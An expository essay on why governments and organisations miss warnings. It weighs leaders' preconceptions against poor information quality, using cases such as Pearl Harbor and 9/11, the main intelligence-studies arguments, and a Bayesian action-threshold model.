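# Why organisations miss warnings: leaders' preconceptions and the quality of information

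## What a missed warning is, and the two explanations for it

After a disaster it often turns out that somebody had warned of it. Intelligence studies, the academic field that examines how governments gather and use secret information, has two main explanations for why the warning did no good. The first is that leaders dismissed a sound warning because it did not fit what they expected. The second is that the information was too poor, ambiguous or late to justify costly action. If the information was at fault, the remedy is better evidence. But if leaders' beliefs were at fault, they would judge better evidence by those same beliefs, so the organisation has to change who decides and how.

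### A briefing in August 2001

On 6 August 2001 President George W. Bush received a CIA briefing article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Five weeks later al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's organisation, flew hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The fullest public account of the article is *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter in the report of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry. Bush had asked his briefers several times that year whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, and the article was the reply. Two of the CIA analysts who worked on it saw a chance to tell him that the danger at home was current and serious. They mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, and recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York. Bush told the commission that he took the article as historical, and that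 he was heartened that about 70 FBI investigations were under way. The National Security Council did not meet in response to the article.

The President may not have taken in what he read, but the article also contained no date or target, much of it concerned events of 1997 to 1999, and the analysts admitted that they could not corroborate the more sensational reports. It was the 36th item on bin Laden or al-Qaeda in the President's briefings that year and the first about an attack in the United States. The specific threats in that spring's briefings had all been overseas, and the government did act there. In June, commanders put troops in six countries on the highest alert, and the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain. Perhaps officials responded where the information was specific, or perhaps where they already expected an attack. According to an April 2004 account in Saylor Academy's *Memo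 Example*, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told the commission that the article was not a real warning, and several commissioners seemed to disagree.

### The terms

Specialists have never agreed on what counts as a warning. Proctor (2024) collects their definitions in *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University. A directive from the Director of Central Intelligence treated warning as a mission, covering everything the agencies do to keep the president and the armed forces from being surprised. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote a handbook on warning, called it an abstraction and a belief. The Pentagon's Defense Warning Network defines it as a communication to a decision-maker about a threat. Most of the writers in Proctor's survey add that a warning succeeds only if it persuades. Henry Kissinger is said to have retorted, "You warned me, but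 you didn't convince me."

A warning is a communicated judgement that a specific harm may be coming, made in time for someone to act. The decision-maker, or leader, is the person with authority to act on it. The definition does not require a warning to persuade the leader, because that would exclude every ignored warning, and the aim is to find out why leaders ignore them. The August article is a borderline case because its writers judged the danger real but could not name a day or a place.

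A strategic surprise is an event that harms a state's or organisation's main interests and finds its leaders unprepared for whether, when, where or how it comes. These four questions come from the political scientist Richard Betts, best known for arguing that intelligence failures are inevitable. Betts was thinking of military attacks, but Arnold, in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, extends the term to upheavals such as the Iranian revolution of 1979, whose leaders were not particularly trying to surprise other countries. A government can know the answer to one of the four questions and miss the rest. The CIA's director, George Tenet, testified publicly in February 2001 that al-Qaeda was the most immediate and serious threat to the country, so by that summer it was less uncertain whether an attack would come than when, where or how. An event can also surprise some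 people more than others. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, ask investigators to establish whom it surprised, how much and when, before assigning blame.

A preconception is a belief that someone holds before seeing the evidence and that shapes how they interpret it. Israeli writers call a shared preconception "the conception". Arnold draws here on Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied misperception and stressed people's tendency to fit new information to what they already believe. Jervis also noted that people are less likely to notice small changes than large ones, which makes a slowly building danger harder to notice.

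Information quality is how well the available evidence separates the dangerous case from the harmless one, not how much evidence there is. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) records that Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, put the number of warnings about terrorist threats in the tens of thousands and probably the hundreds of thousands. He thought that one more, about a suicide hijacking, would have been hard to spot. Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote the classic study of Pearl Harbor, called evidence that points to the coming event "signal" and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise", and the two are easy to tell apart after the event.

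Receptivity is a decision-maker's readiness to consider a warning on its merits. It does not require agreement.

Inside a company or a space agency, the warning often comes from a safety evaluation, which is a test or expert review of whether a system is safe enough to build, run or release. A dissenting evaluation is a safety evaluation or expert objection that contradicts the organisation's preferred decision. Unlike at Pearl Harbor, the harm would come from the organisation's own plan, and there is usually no enemy working to hide it. Leaders can often order another test, but they may lack time. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan-Riekhof and Lin, 2026) points out that once a new technology is out, it may be too late to shape its uses.

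### Three stages, five grades

A warning can fail at several points between the first clue and the decision. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) divides this process into three stages.

At the analysis stage, analysts have to understand the threat accurately and in time. This is hard even with plenty of data, because the data seldom point to a single outcome and because a strategic surprise by nature breaks with the status quo.

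At the process stage, the warning has to reach someone who can act. It passes through many units, any of which can stop or delay it, and delay makes it less useful because defences take time to mobilise. The last messages about a Japanese attack arrived on the morning of 7 December 1941, when it may already have been too late for effective action at Pearl Harbor.

At the politics stage, Ikani requires the decision-maker to consider the warning on its merits, but not to follow it. A leader can pass this stage by weighing a warning and dismissing it "on substance", but fails by setting it aside for career reasons or out of attachment to the status quo.

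That line is harder to draw in practice. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the French and German governments doubted the American warnings, and Ikani attributes much of the doubt to the American intelligence failure over Iraq two decades earlier. Discounting a source for its past errors is sensible up to a point, but it is not obvious when a judgement about the source's record becomes a preconception about it.

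Ikani gives each stage one of five grades:

| Grade | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Analysts judge the threat accurately | The warning reaches decision-makers in effective form | They accept it and consider action, with time to avert or reduce the harm |
| Near success | Nearly complete, with minor errors | Small delays, still time to act | They broadly understand it and have workable options |
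| Moderate success/failure | Gaps or some wrong interpretations | Delay or confusion narrows the response | Bias or low receptivity limits the options, but some action follows |
| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Limited action, owing to bias, competing interests, unclear responsibility or few options |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | No timely, effective communication | They do not understand it, have no options or cannot agree; the response is late or absent |

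She uses grades because people attach the labels "success" and "failure" afterwards, usually based on the outcome. If analysts saw a threat and their reports reached leaders who ignored them, calling the whole process a failure invites scapegoating and reform of the parts that worked. A warning that lets leaders deter an attack will look like a false alarm, because the attack never happens. Ikani counts the American warning about Ukraine as a success in Washington, where the administration fully accepted it, even though the invasion went ahead. Separate grades also expose trade-offs, such as when an analyst makes a finding less accurate by simplifying it so that a minister will listen.

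Proctor (2025), in his review *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, describes a cruder scheme that Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie use in the 2024 book of sixteen cases they edited. In a Type A failure the intelligence service does not detect and communicate the threat, and in a Type B failure policymakers do not act on the warning. The scheme is easy to apply to clear cases, though Proctor finds others in the book where the type is debatable. Its drawback is that Type A groups analysts who saw nothing with analysts who saw the danger but could not get word out.

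Even Ikani's finer grid does not settle the dispute between the two explanations, because it shows where a warning failed but not why. A poor grade for politics may reflect a leader's fixed belief, but it may equally reflect a shortage of options or a quarrel among ministers who all believed the warning. A poor grade for analysis may come from thin evidence or from the analysts' own preconceptions.

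### What each explanation leads one to expect

According to the preconception explanation, leaders miss warnings because they demand far more proof before believing a report that contradicts their expectations than one that agrees with them. Nobody can read dozens of reports a day without expectations, and these are usually right, so leaders are not foolish to have them. If this explanation fits a case, the records should show that a clear warning reached the leader with time to spare. The leader's recorded reasons for rejecting it should concern how the adversary was bound to behave much more than flaws in the evidence. People who saw the same evidence but did not share the leader's belief should have been more alarmed.

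Something close to this happened in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Arnold recounts that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Sidney Souers, President Truman's national security adviser, at first refused to believe the compelling evidence of the test. Souers hoped that there had been a reactor accident. The evidence was no longer a warning, since the bomb had already gone off, but the two men held to their existing belief despite it.

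In the information explanation, the leader is equally reasonable. Before the event, the evidence was consistent with several outcomes, most alarms came to nothing, and each response took money and attention. Leaders have to set an action threshold, a probability of harm above which they will act, and the evidence did not put the probability above it. If this explanation is right, the records should contain vague or conflicting warnings and a history of similar alarms that passed without incident. We would also expect leaders to have acted on other occasions when they had something specific, and competent outsiders with no stake in the leader's belief to have made the same mistake.

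The 1979 revolution in Iran allows a check of that last kind. Arnold reports Jervis's observation that countries with weaker ties to the Shah do not seem to have seen the revolution coming any more clearly than the United States did. This is evidence against Washington's attachment to the Shah as the main cause of the American surprise, though the United States and the other governments may have shared some different false belief.

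The records of August 2001 offer some support for both explanations. Bush had asked about attacks at home, which suggests some receptivity. He also told the commission that he would have acted if his advisers had told him of a cell in the United States, though nobody can now test that claim. The 9/11 Commission concluded that both he and President Clinton knew bin Laden was dangerous but did not fully grasp how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon, and that "the threat had not yet become compelling". Either thin evidence or a firm belief that terrorism meant occasional attacks with limited casualties would have produced that state of mind.

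Ikani and colleagues note that people's memories change to suit their present needs, so decision-makers may exaggerate their surprise to justify having done nothing, and analysts may play down theirs because it implies professional failure. Documents from before the event are therefore better evidence for either explanation than interviews conducted afterwards.

### Information that does not travel

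Neither explanation fully accounts for some failures, in which the organisation has the information but the person who needs it does not. On 5 July 2001 Clarke convened officials from several domestic agencies to hear about the threat. Those who attended told the 9/11 Commission that they had been told not to pass the information on, although one National Security Council official remembered a looser message. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary to share with field offices but never received one. On 7 August a wider group of officials received a version of the article prepared for the President, with the same title but without the reference to hijackings or the surveillance in New York.

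The person at the end of such a chain really does have poor information, so to them the case looks like the information explanation. But the organisation as a whole has better evidence than any one member knows. Preconceptions can also play a part, since someone chose what to leave out, and an official who thinks a danger is remote will not push to circulate news of it. Secrecy rules, rivalry between agencies and overload can have the same effect without any preconception. An organisational failure also needs its own remedy, because neither a better sensor nor a more open-minded president would have sent the summary to the immigration officers.

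### Analysts, chiefs and leaders

Analysts, as well as leaders, can have preconceptions. In August 1999, security analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among the things bin Laden might attempt. But they assumed that hijackers want to bargain, and judged a suicide hijacking unlikely because it would leave no opportunity for dialogue about freeing prisoners.

Chiefs, the officials who manage analysts and decide what to pass upwards, can hold preconceptions too. The head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center until 1999 discounted alarms about a catastrophic threat as relevant only to chemical, biological or nuclear attack. A few months before the hijackings of 11 September 2001, he still wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" terrorism. A chief with such a belief can stop a warning before it reaches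 any political or corporate leader. More generally, Ikani and colleagues observe that senior officials sometimes ignore or disbelieve their juniors' assessments.

They propose separate standards for analysts and decision-makers. Analysts should be accurate, timely and convincing. Decision-makers should give a warning due attention, keep an open mind towards claims that conflict with their own view, and accept sound threat analysis, but they may still decide that other matters come first. The standards are lower when the case was hard to diagnose or other crises crowded the agenda. Chiefs need to meet both sets of standards because they receive warnings from below and issue them to those above.

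A belief can also pass from one group to another. Johnson and Souers thought the Soviet bomb was years away because they had received American intelligence estimates that gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. The analysts' error had become the leaders' preconception by the time the evidence of the test came in.

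## The arguments in intelligence studies

By late 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, yet the attack on Pearl Harbor took the fleet by surprise. Much of the scholarship on missed warnings grew out of attempts to explain why.

### Signals and noise

Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that the American government had plenty of relevant information, but nobody was in a position to pick it out. The information was spread across several agencies, and other evidence pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucratic routine slowed some reports, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them. She concluded that the signals look clear only to someone who already knows what happened next.

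One message illustrates her argument. On 24 September 1941 Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. The Americans had translated the message by mid-October. In hindsight it looks like preparation for an air raid. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, including Manila and Panama, and officers in Washington could attribute the extra detail requested about Pearl Harbor to Japanese thoroughness.

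This is mostly the information explanation, but expectations also matter, because an officer decides what to treat as noise partly by what he expects Japan to do. The economist Thomas Schelling gave expectations more weight in his foreword to the book, where he warned of a "poverty of expectations", an obsession with a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely. In a passage that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces, he added causes that have little to do with belief, such as a contingency that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, or a decision that drags on because officials disagree. He also noted that people tend not to respond to a crisis until they are sure it is one, by which time it is usually too late.

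Wohlstetter's account is weakest in its use of the word "signal". She knew the danger of hindsight, but she still had to identify the signals by working back from the attack. In October 1941, the message to Honolulu may have been barely stronger evidence of a raid on Hawaii than similar messages were of a raid on Panama. If so, the information was plentiful but of poor quality.

### Reasonable people who are wrong

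In 1962 the CIA failed to foresee that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. Sherman Kent, who chaired the agency's Board of National Estimates, later explained that its analysts could not believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake. It arguably was a mistake, since Khrushchev had to remove the missiles. The analysts had a sensible view of Soviet interests, but their forecast was still wrong.

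Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), separates two meanings of intelligence failure. In the first, an estimate turns out to be wrong. In the second, analysts do worse than anyone could reasonably expect, given the information they had. The best-supported conclusion can still be false, especially when an adversary is hiding things, and when only a few people know his intentions and these can change quickly. Yet investigators often infer from a wrong estimate that the analysts reasoned badly.

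One of Jervis's two main cases is the American belief, before the invasion of 2003, that Iraq had active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. This was closer to a false alarm than to a missed warning, but the same reasoning applies to both. The evidence was scattered, ambiguous and often misleading. Jervis found significant errors in the analysis but judged the analysts' inferences reasonable. At several points they made more sense of the evidence than the correct conclusion did. He thought better analysis would have made the CIA less certain but would not have led it to a fundamentally different conclusion. He also rejected the common explanation that pressure from the Bush administration produced the estimates.

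A critic could object that if expectations justify reading ambiguous evidence in their favour, a leader need never change his mind. Jervis does set some limits. He wants analysts to state a belief in a form that evidence could refute, ask what they should be seeing if it were true, and treat the absence of that evidence as informative. Someone who has done none of this and is still sure of the answer is overconfident, and overconfidence is better evidence of a harmful preconception than a wrong answer is.

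Jervis admits that his own study cannot test a causal claim, because both of the cases he chose, Iran and Iraq, were failures. The habits of mind he found may be just as common among people who get the answer right.

### How a conception lasts

In *Surprise Attack* (1988), Kam examines from the victim's side why expectations that may have been reasonable at the start survive months of contrary reports. He treats surprise as a combination of an event that contradicts the victim's expectations, a lack of advance warning, and a lack of preparation.

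His explanation begins with the individual analyst. Contrary evidence usually arrives in small pieces, and the analyst compares each new piece with the established view. A troop movement could be an exercise, a bluff or a defensive measure, so the analyst keeps the view. When that movement turns out to be harmless, the next one looks harmless too. The established view can therefore survive evidence that would have overturned it if all of it had arrived at once.

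Other people then make the conception harder to dislodge. Members of a small group feel pressure to conform, and an expert may hesitate to contradict a leader. Rival military branches coordinate badly. Decision-makers who are committed to a policy influence what the intelligence services look for and how they report it. By the time a leader asks for a second opinion, the people around him may all hold the same belief for the same reasons, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Kam is therefore pessimistic about safeguards and regards surprise attack as very hard to prevent.

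The habit of explaining away contrary evidence, which Kam describes, also protects true beliefs. In most years a troop movement really is an exercise, and an analyst who explains it away is right. Kam shows how a conception can persist, but because he studies victims of surprise, he cannot show how often the same persistence kept a government from mobilising needlessly.

### Leaders who hear and dismiss

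In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts argues that the main cause of intelligence failures is leaders' psychology, and that analysts' failure to find relevant data matters less. He applies this to all the failures he considers, which are failures to warn of an attack, to judge how military operations are going, and to supply intelligence for long-term strategic planning. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Analysis and decision also influence each other, so he sees no way to separate a failure of intelligence from a failure of policy.

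American bombing in Vietnam is one of his examples. The CIA began criticising the results of bombing even before the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of August 1964. But the agency was ambivalent, and occasionally produced more hopeful assessments. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, drew President Johnson's attention to one of these.

This example also shows a tension in Betts's thesis. He holds that leaders' psychology causes most major failures, and that ambiguous evidence makes certainty impossible for analysts. But if the evidence was ambiguous, a leader who rejected the alarming reading did not obviously make a psychological error. Betts could answer that psychology has more influence when evidence is ambiguous, since clear evidence would leave a leader little to interpret. That is plausible, but it means his thesis needs both explanations. It also means an investigator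 cannot establish a leader's bias just by finding a correct report in the files, because the same files may hold an incorrect report that looked as good.

### The case against procedural reform

The usual proposals for keeping leaders from misreading warnings are procedures that make them consider an opposing view. Betts reviewed these proposals and concluded that each was either impractical, given how little time leaders have, or likely to create new problems while solving old ones.

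**Worst-case analysis** means planning on the assumption that the enemy will do the most damaging thing he can. No state has the resources to guard against everything its analysts can imagine. Mobilising against a possible attack may also convince the other side that it is about to be attacked, and repeated alarms wear out the people who must respond to them. In 1973 the Israeli command put the probability of an Arab attack higher in May than in October. After being wrong in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he failed to sway his colleagues when he was right.

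Betts also repeats a story about a retired British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year he rejected his worried colleagues' predictions of war, and he was "only wrong twice". On a simple count of correct forecasts he would beat any worst-case analyst, although his two errors were presumably the world wars. The story shows why leaders learn to discount alarmists, and why the share of correct forecasts is a bad measure of a warning system. Betts's objections are much weaker where a precaution takes few resources and does not provoke anyone.

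The political scientist Alexander George proposed **multiple advocacy**, in which a leader hears competing views instead of receiving one agreed recommendation. The advocates should be roughly equal, with no major imbalance in power, influence, competence, information, analytic resources or bargaining skills. Betts replied that a government can equalise resources and the right to take part, but can rarely equalise the rest by design. Even if it could, with imperfect data and little time the procedure would strengthen wrong arguments as well as right ones. A leader who is no expert would also have to choose between experts who disagree, and might well choose the one he agreed with at the start.

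It would also take time that leaders do not have. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never managed to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work.

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not he believes the argument. Colleagues know he is playing a part, so they can discount what he says. If he does it routinely, he is bound to raise many false alarms. He may even make the group more confident, because its members feel they have considered the objections.

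Something similar happened to George Ball, the under-secretary of state who opposed escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the Johnson administration, described in *The Atlantic Monthly* in 1968 how Ball's colleagues came to treat him as their in-house devil's advocate. They invited him to state his objections from time to time and felt they had given the other side a fair hearing, while the escalation continued. The example is worse for the reform because Ball's objections were sincere, and the role still took the force out of them.

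Some remedies for missed warnings conflict with each other. A Senate committee criticised American decision-makers for attending to the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis, a habit that contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In the October War of 1973, officials had made the opposite mistake, disregarding warning signs because analysts had played down the chance of war in their finished reports. Requiring leaders to trust the analysts would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

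Betts is also sceptical of reorganisation. After the 1973 war, reformers proposed six changes to Israeli intelligence, including a special adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry and a central evaluation unit. Betts matched each with something the United States had already tried, yet American intelligence had misjudged the same war. He also argues that reforms atrophy, so even a good one may have weakened by the time it is needed.

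These arguments show that every procedure has drawbacks, but not that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. That depends on how often each fault occurs, and Betts had cases and reasoning to go on rather than rates. He accepts that although some failures are inevitable, not every failure is. According to the account of his later book in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print*, he recommends incremental rather than radical reform because nobody can perfect one function of intelligence without damaging others. For instance, experts usually predict better than non-experts, but non-experts may do better in unusual situations, so an agency cannot simply hire one or the other.

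The dispute continues in Israel. In *Strategic Surprise*, published by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, Barnea (2025) objects to treating surprise as almost inevitable and wants the debate to turn to preventing it. Jervis gives a reason to doubt that past reforms were fair tests. Leaders always say they want better intelligence, but weak intelligence leaves them free to follow their own preferences and gives them someone to blame. He thinks this is partly why governments rarely implement reforms in full.

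### Was the warning ever good enough?

Betts has also argued that most of the surprise attacks that opened major wars after 1939 need not have been surprises, because the victims had substantial evidence beforehand. Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), disputes that premise. He compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, for which the US Navy was ready, and attributes the difference mainly to the quality of the information. He concludes that victims of the classic surprises lacked good warning, and that leaders who have high-quality information tend to act on it.

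Levite restated the argument after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In *How Was Israel Caught Off-Guard?* (2024), he finds two faults in the literature. Scholars assume that the available warning was more than adequate, but they have no benchmark for judging it, which would require knowing how often the same indicators appeared when no attack followed. They also conflate failing to foresee an attack with failing to be ready for one. A country with adequate forces and plans can misjudge the enemy's intentions and still contain the damage, so Levite advises governments to rely more on preparedness and less on prediction.

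However, he attributes the 2023 failure to more than a shortage of intelligence on Hamas's intentions. He also lists cultural arrogance, the dismissal of warnings from junior women in observation units, and a prime minister who was less receptive because he found Hamas politically useful. He shares Betts's doubts about devil's advocacy. Israeli intelligence adopted the practice after 1973, but he reports that it declined over time.

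Midway is also a favourable case for the claim that leaders act on good information. The United States was already at war with Japan, so its commanders expected to fight and had little to lose politically by preparing. A leader in peacetime who accepts a warning may have to abandon a policy or risk starting a war. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* summarises three cases that Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett offer against Levite. They hold that American intelligence produced unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognise it because they were pursuing policies that conflicted with it. Levite, however, distrusts labels like "unambiguous" when someone applies them afterwards. These cases count against him only if the warnings would have looked unambiguous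 to a reader who did not know what followed.

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, tries to combine the two explanations in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compares failures with successes, as Jervis says one must, and finds that prevention required both precise, tactical-level intelligence about the coming attack and decision-makers who were willing to listen and act. He rejects the usual advice that agencies need more imagination or should get better at piecing information together. Broad warnings that an enemy is dangerous are common and seldom produce action. The briefing article of August 2001 fell short of Dahl's standard because it gave no date or target.

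Dahl's second condition, receptivity, is harder to use than his first. He ties it to whether leaders believe in the threat and trust their intelligence services. Both should be visible in records from before the decision, and an investigator has to look for them there, because the theory cannot be tested if the only sign that a leader was receptive is that he acted. The two conditions may also depend on each other. A precise report can make a sceptical leader receptive, and a leader who does not believe in the threat may never order the collection that would produce a precise report. Dahl's evidence is also uneven. Beyond his main comparison, he covers nine surprise attacks briefly and from the American side, so his treatment of the 1973 war does not examine how receptive Israel's leaders were.

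His advice also does not apply to every kind of danger. A spy may steal the plan for an attack, but nobody had a timetable for the fall of the Shah, so no agency could have supplied precise tactical warning of it. Leaders who act only on that kind of information will miss dangers that build up without anyone planning them.

### Agencies that did not adapt

In *Spying Blind* (2007), a study of the CIA and the FBI before September 2001, the political scientist Amy Zegart looks for the cause of missed warnings in the design of the agencies. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a visa to enter the United States. Putting him on a watchlist could have kept him out, but the CIA did not do so until August 2001, when he was already in the country. The following month he helped hijack the aircraft that struck the Pentagon.

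Zegart attributes this to both agencies' failure to adapt after the Cold War, which had shaped them, rather than to one careless officer or one complacent president. They failed to adapt although officials and outside commissions could see that terrorism was a growing threat. She gives three reasons. An agency's routines and culture make it hard to change. Presidents, legislators and officials gain little from the long, thankless work of reform. The American system of government also divides power so widely that opponents can block a reform at many points.

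One objection to the structural argument is that the same agencies, with the same habits, stopped some plots and missed others, so structure can explain why failures were likely but not why this one happened. Al-Mihdhar's name also stands out more now than it did in 2000, when it was one of many. But the structural argument does not depend heavily on hindsight, because watchlisting a suspected terrorist who has a visa takes very little effort and is worthwhile even if nobody can tell what he is planning.

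### Contradictions and different stages

Honig, in *Surprise Attacks: Are They Inevitable?* (2008), distinguishes an orthodox school, which regards surprise as nearly inevitable, from a revisionist school, which thinks it more avoidable. This division is separate from the one between preconceptions and information. Wohlstetter and Betts are both orthodox, but Wohlstetter stresses the quality of information and Betts stresses leaders' preconceptions. Levite, a revisionist, also stresses the quality of information.

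Wohlstetter and Levite are closer than their schools suggest. Both describe information that did not distinguish an attack on Hawaii from the alternatives, but they disagree over whether better collection could have supplied information that did. Betts and Levite, however, contradict each other over whether the victims of the classic attacks had adequate warning, and nobody can settle that by collecting more signals from the archives of countries that suffered an attack. Levite also contradicts Borer, Twining and Burkett over whether leaders act on high-quality warning. Dahl's answer, that they do if they are receptive, helps only if someone can measure receptivity separately from whether leaders act.

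Betts and Zegart both expect reforms to disappoint, but for incompatible reasons. Betts thinks reforms cause new problems and lose their effect over time, while Zegart argues that the agencies largely avoided carrying them out. If she is right, failures after past reforms are weak evidence about whether thorough reform would work.

Other disagreements disappear when we ask which of Ikani's three stages each writer is describing. Jervis's cases mainly concern analysis. Kam starts with analysis and follows the conception up to the leader. Zegart is mostly concerned with process, and Betts's central claim is about politics. Even in the same disaster, Betts could be right that leaders dismiss sound warnings and Zegart could be right that agencies fail to deliver them. We can't tell from the CIA's delay in watchlisting al-Mihdhar what President Bush would have done with a precise warning, because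 he never received one.

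## A decision model that separates the two explanations

Betts thinks leaders usually had adequate warning and Levite thinks they did not, but neither puts a number on "adequate". A simple model from probability theory does, using three quantities: how likely the leader thought the danger was to begin with, how much the warning should have changed his mind, and how sure he had to be before acting. The leaders and evaluators in the examples are imaginary, and their numbers only show how the three quantities combine.

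### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, because out of 100 such cases one is dangerous and 99 are harmless. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of danger before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is no danger. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

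In *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, McClelland (2011) gives the example of a company where 2% of employees take drugs. Its drug test flags 95% of users and 5% of everyone else, so the likelihood ratio is 19. The prior odds that an employee takes drugs are 2 to 98. A positive test multiplies those odds by 19, which makes them 38 to 98, or a probability of 28%. Among 1,000 employees, the test flags 19 users and 49 non-users. Although the test is very good, most of the people it flags are innocent because non-users far outnumber users. Terrorist attacks are rarer than drug use, so McClelland expects even an excellent warning system to produce many false alarms for each real threat it finds.

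In this model, the prior represents the leader's preconception and the likelihood ratio the quality of the information. One report that seldom appears unless an attack is coming raises the estimated probability of attack more than a thousand reports that would have arrived anyway.

The CIA once sponsored research on using Bayes' rule for strategic warning. Jack Zlotnick, an agency analyst who took part, describes the method in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, while a computer kept the running odds. If an analyst judged that troops were twice as likely to move to a border when war was imminent as when it was not, the analyst entered a ratio of 2. Zlotnick thought this freed analysts from defending their earlier conclusions, because nobody asked them to restate those conclusions. Someone who considers war very unlikely can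 still agree that a particular report points strongly towards it.

The method works less well for evidence that may change what the adversary does. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. He hoped to deter the shipments, so his warnings might have made them less likely. An analyst applying the rule mechanically would still count the warnings as a sign that missiles were coming, since Kennedy was more likely to issue them if that was true.

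### The action threshold

A leader who knows the probability of harm still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the formula that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed for doctors making this decision. The benefit, B, is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it. The harm, H, is how much worse off a healthy patient is with the treatment than without it. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H).

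If p is the probability of danger, acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. Acting is therefore worthwhile when pB is larger than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to the formula. Suppose needless action loses 1 and justified action brings a net gain of 19. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. At that probability, a leader who acted 20 times would on average gain 19 once and lose 1 nineteen times, breaking even.

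Thresholds vary widely with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* criticises military planners for counting on a warning that leaves no doubt. In the model, waiting until one is 95% sure makes sense only if a needless response does 19 times as much harm as a justified one does good. That could be true of a pre-emptive war, but it is very unlikely to be true of cancelling leave.

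### One warning, several leaders

Suppose a warning with a likelihood ratio of 20 reaches three leaders. Leader A starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The warning raises the odds to 20 to 99, or 17%, which is above the 5% threshold, so A acts. Leader B starts at 0.1%, or 1 to 999. The same warning raises B's probability to only 2%, so B does nothing. B would need a warning with a ratio of about 53 to act. Leader C starts at 1%, like A, but wrongly reads the ratio as 2, so C also ends at 2% and does nothing.

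| Leader | Prior | Ratio as the leader reads it | Posterior | Threshold | Acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20 | 17% | 5% | Yes |
| B | 0.1% | 20 | 2% | 5% | No |
| C | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | No |
| D | 1% | 20 | 17% | 21% | No |

An outside observer can't tell B from C, but they need different help. B accepts that the warning is reliable and could be persuaded by a second one, or by records showing that such dangers arise more often than once in a thousand cases. More warnings of the same kind will do little for C, who will misread them too and needs someone to explain the evidence.

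B may be right. If the danger arises once in a thousand cases, A has overestimated its frequency tenfold and is acting when the true probability after the warning is 2%. A low prior is a harmful preconception only if the leader had no good grounds for it.

C's reading of the ratio as 2 may have the same origin as B's prior. Zlotnick observed that an analyst's opinion of a report's accuracy depends on what he already believes. The disbelief that Kent described may have led analysts in 1962 to doubt Cuban refugees' sightings of missiles. An analyst who doubts a report for this reason uses one belief twice, first to set the prior and then to discount the report. If B also read the ratio as 2, B's final probability would be 0.2%.

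Sometimes, though, a ratio near 1 is correct. Zlotnick imagined a large country that threatens a small neighbour for months and then moves troops to the border. By then the threats have ruled out a peaceful outcome, leaving only invasion or extreme pressure short of invasion. The troop movement is about equally likely under both, so it barely changes the odds, even though it will look like the decisive clue after an invasion.

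Leader D agrees with A about the danger and the evidence but rates the harm from a needless alarm at 5 rather than 1, perhaps because D would take the blame. That raises the threshold to 21%. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that policymakers suffer visible, personal consequences when they act on a warning that proves wrong. Neither of the two main explanations covers D, who has good information and no mistaken belief about the threat.

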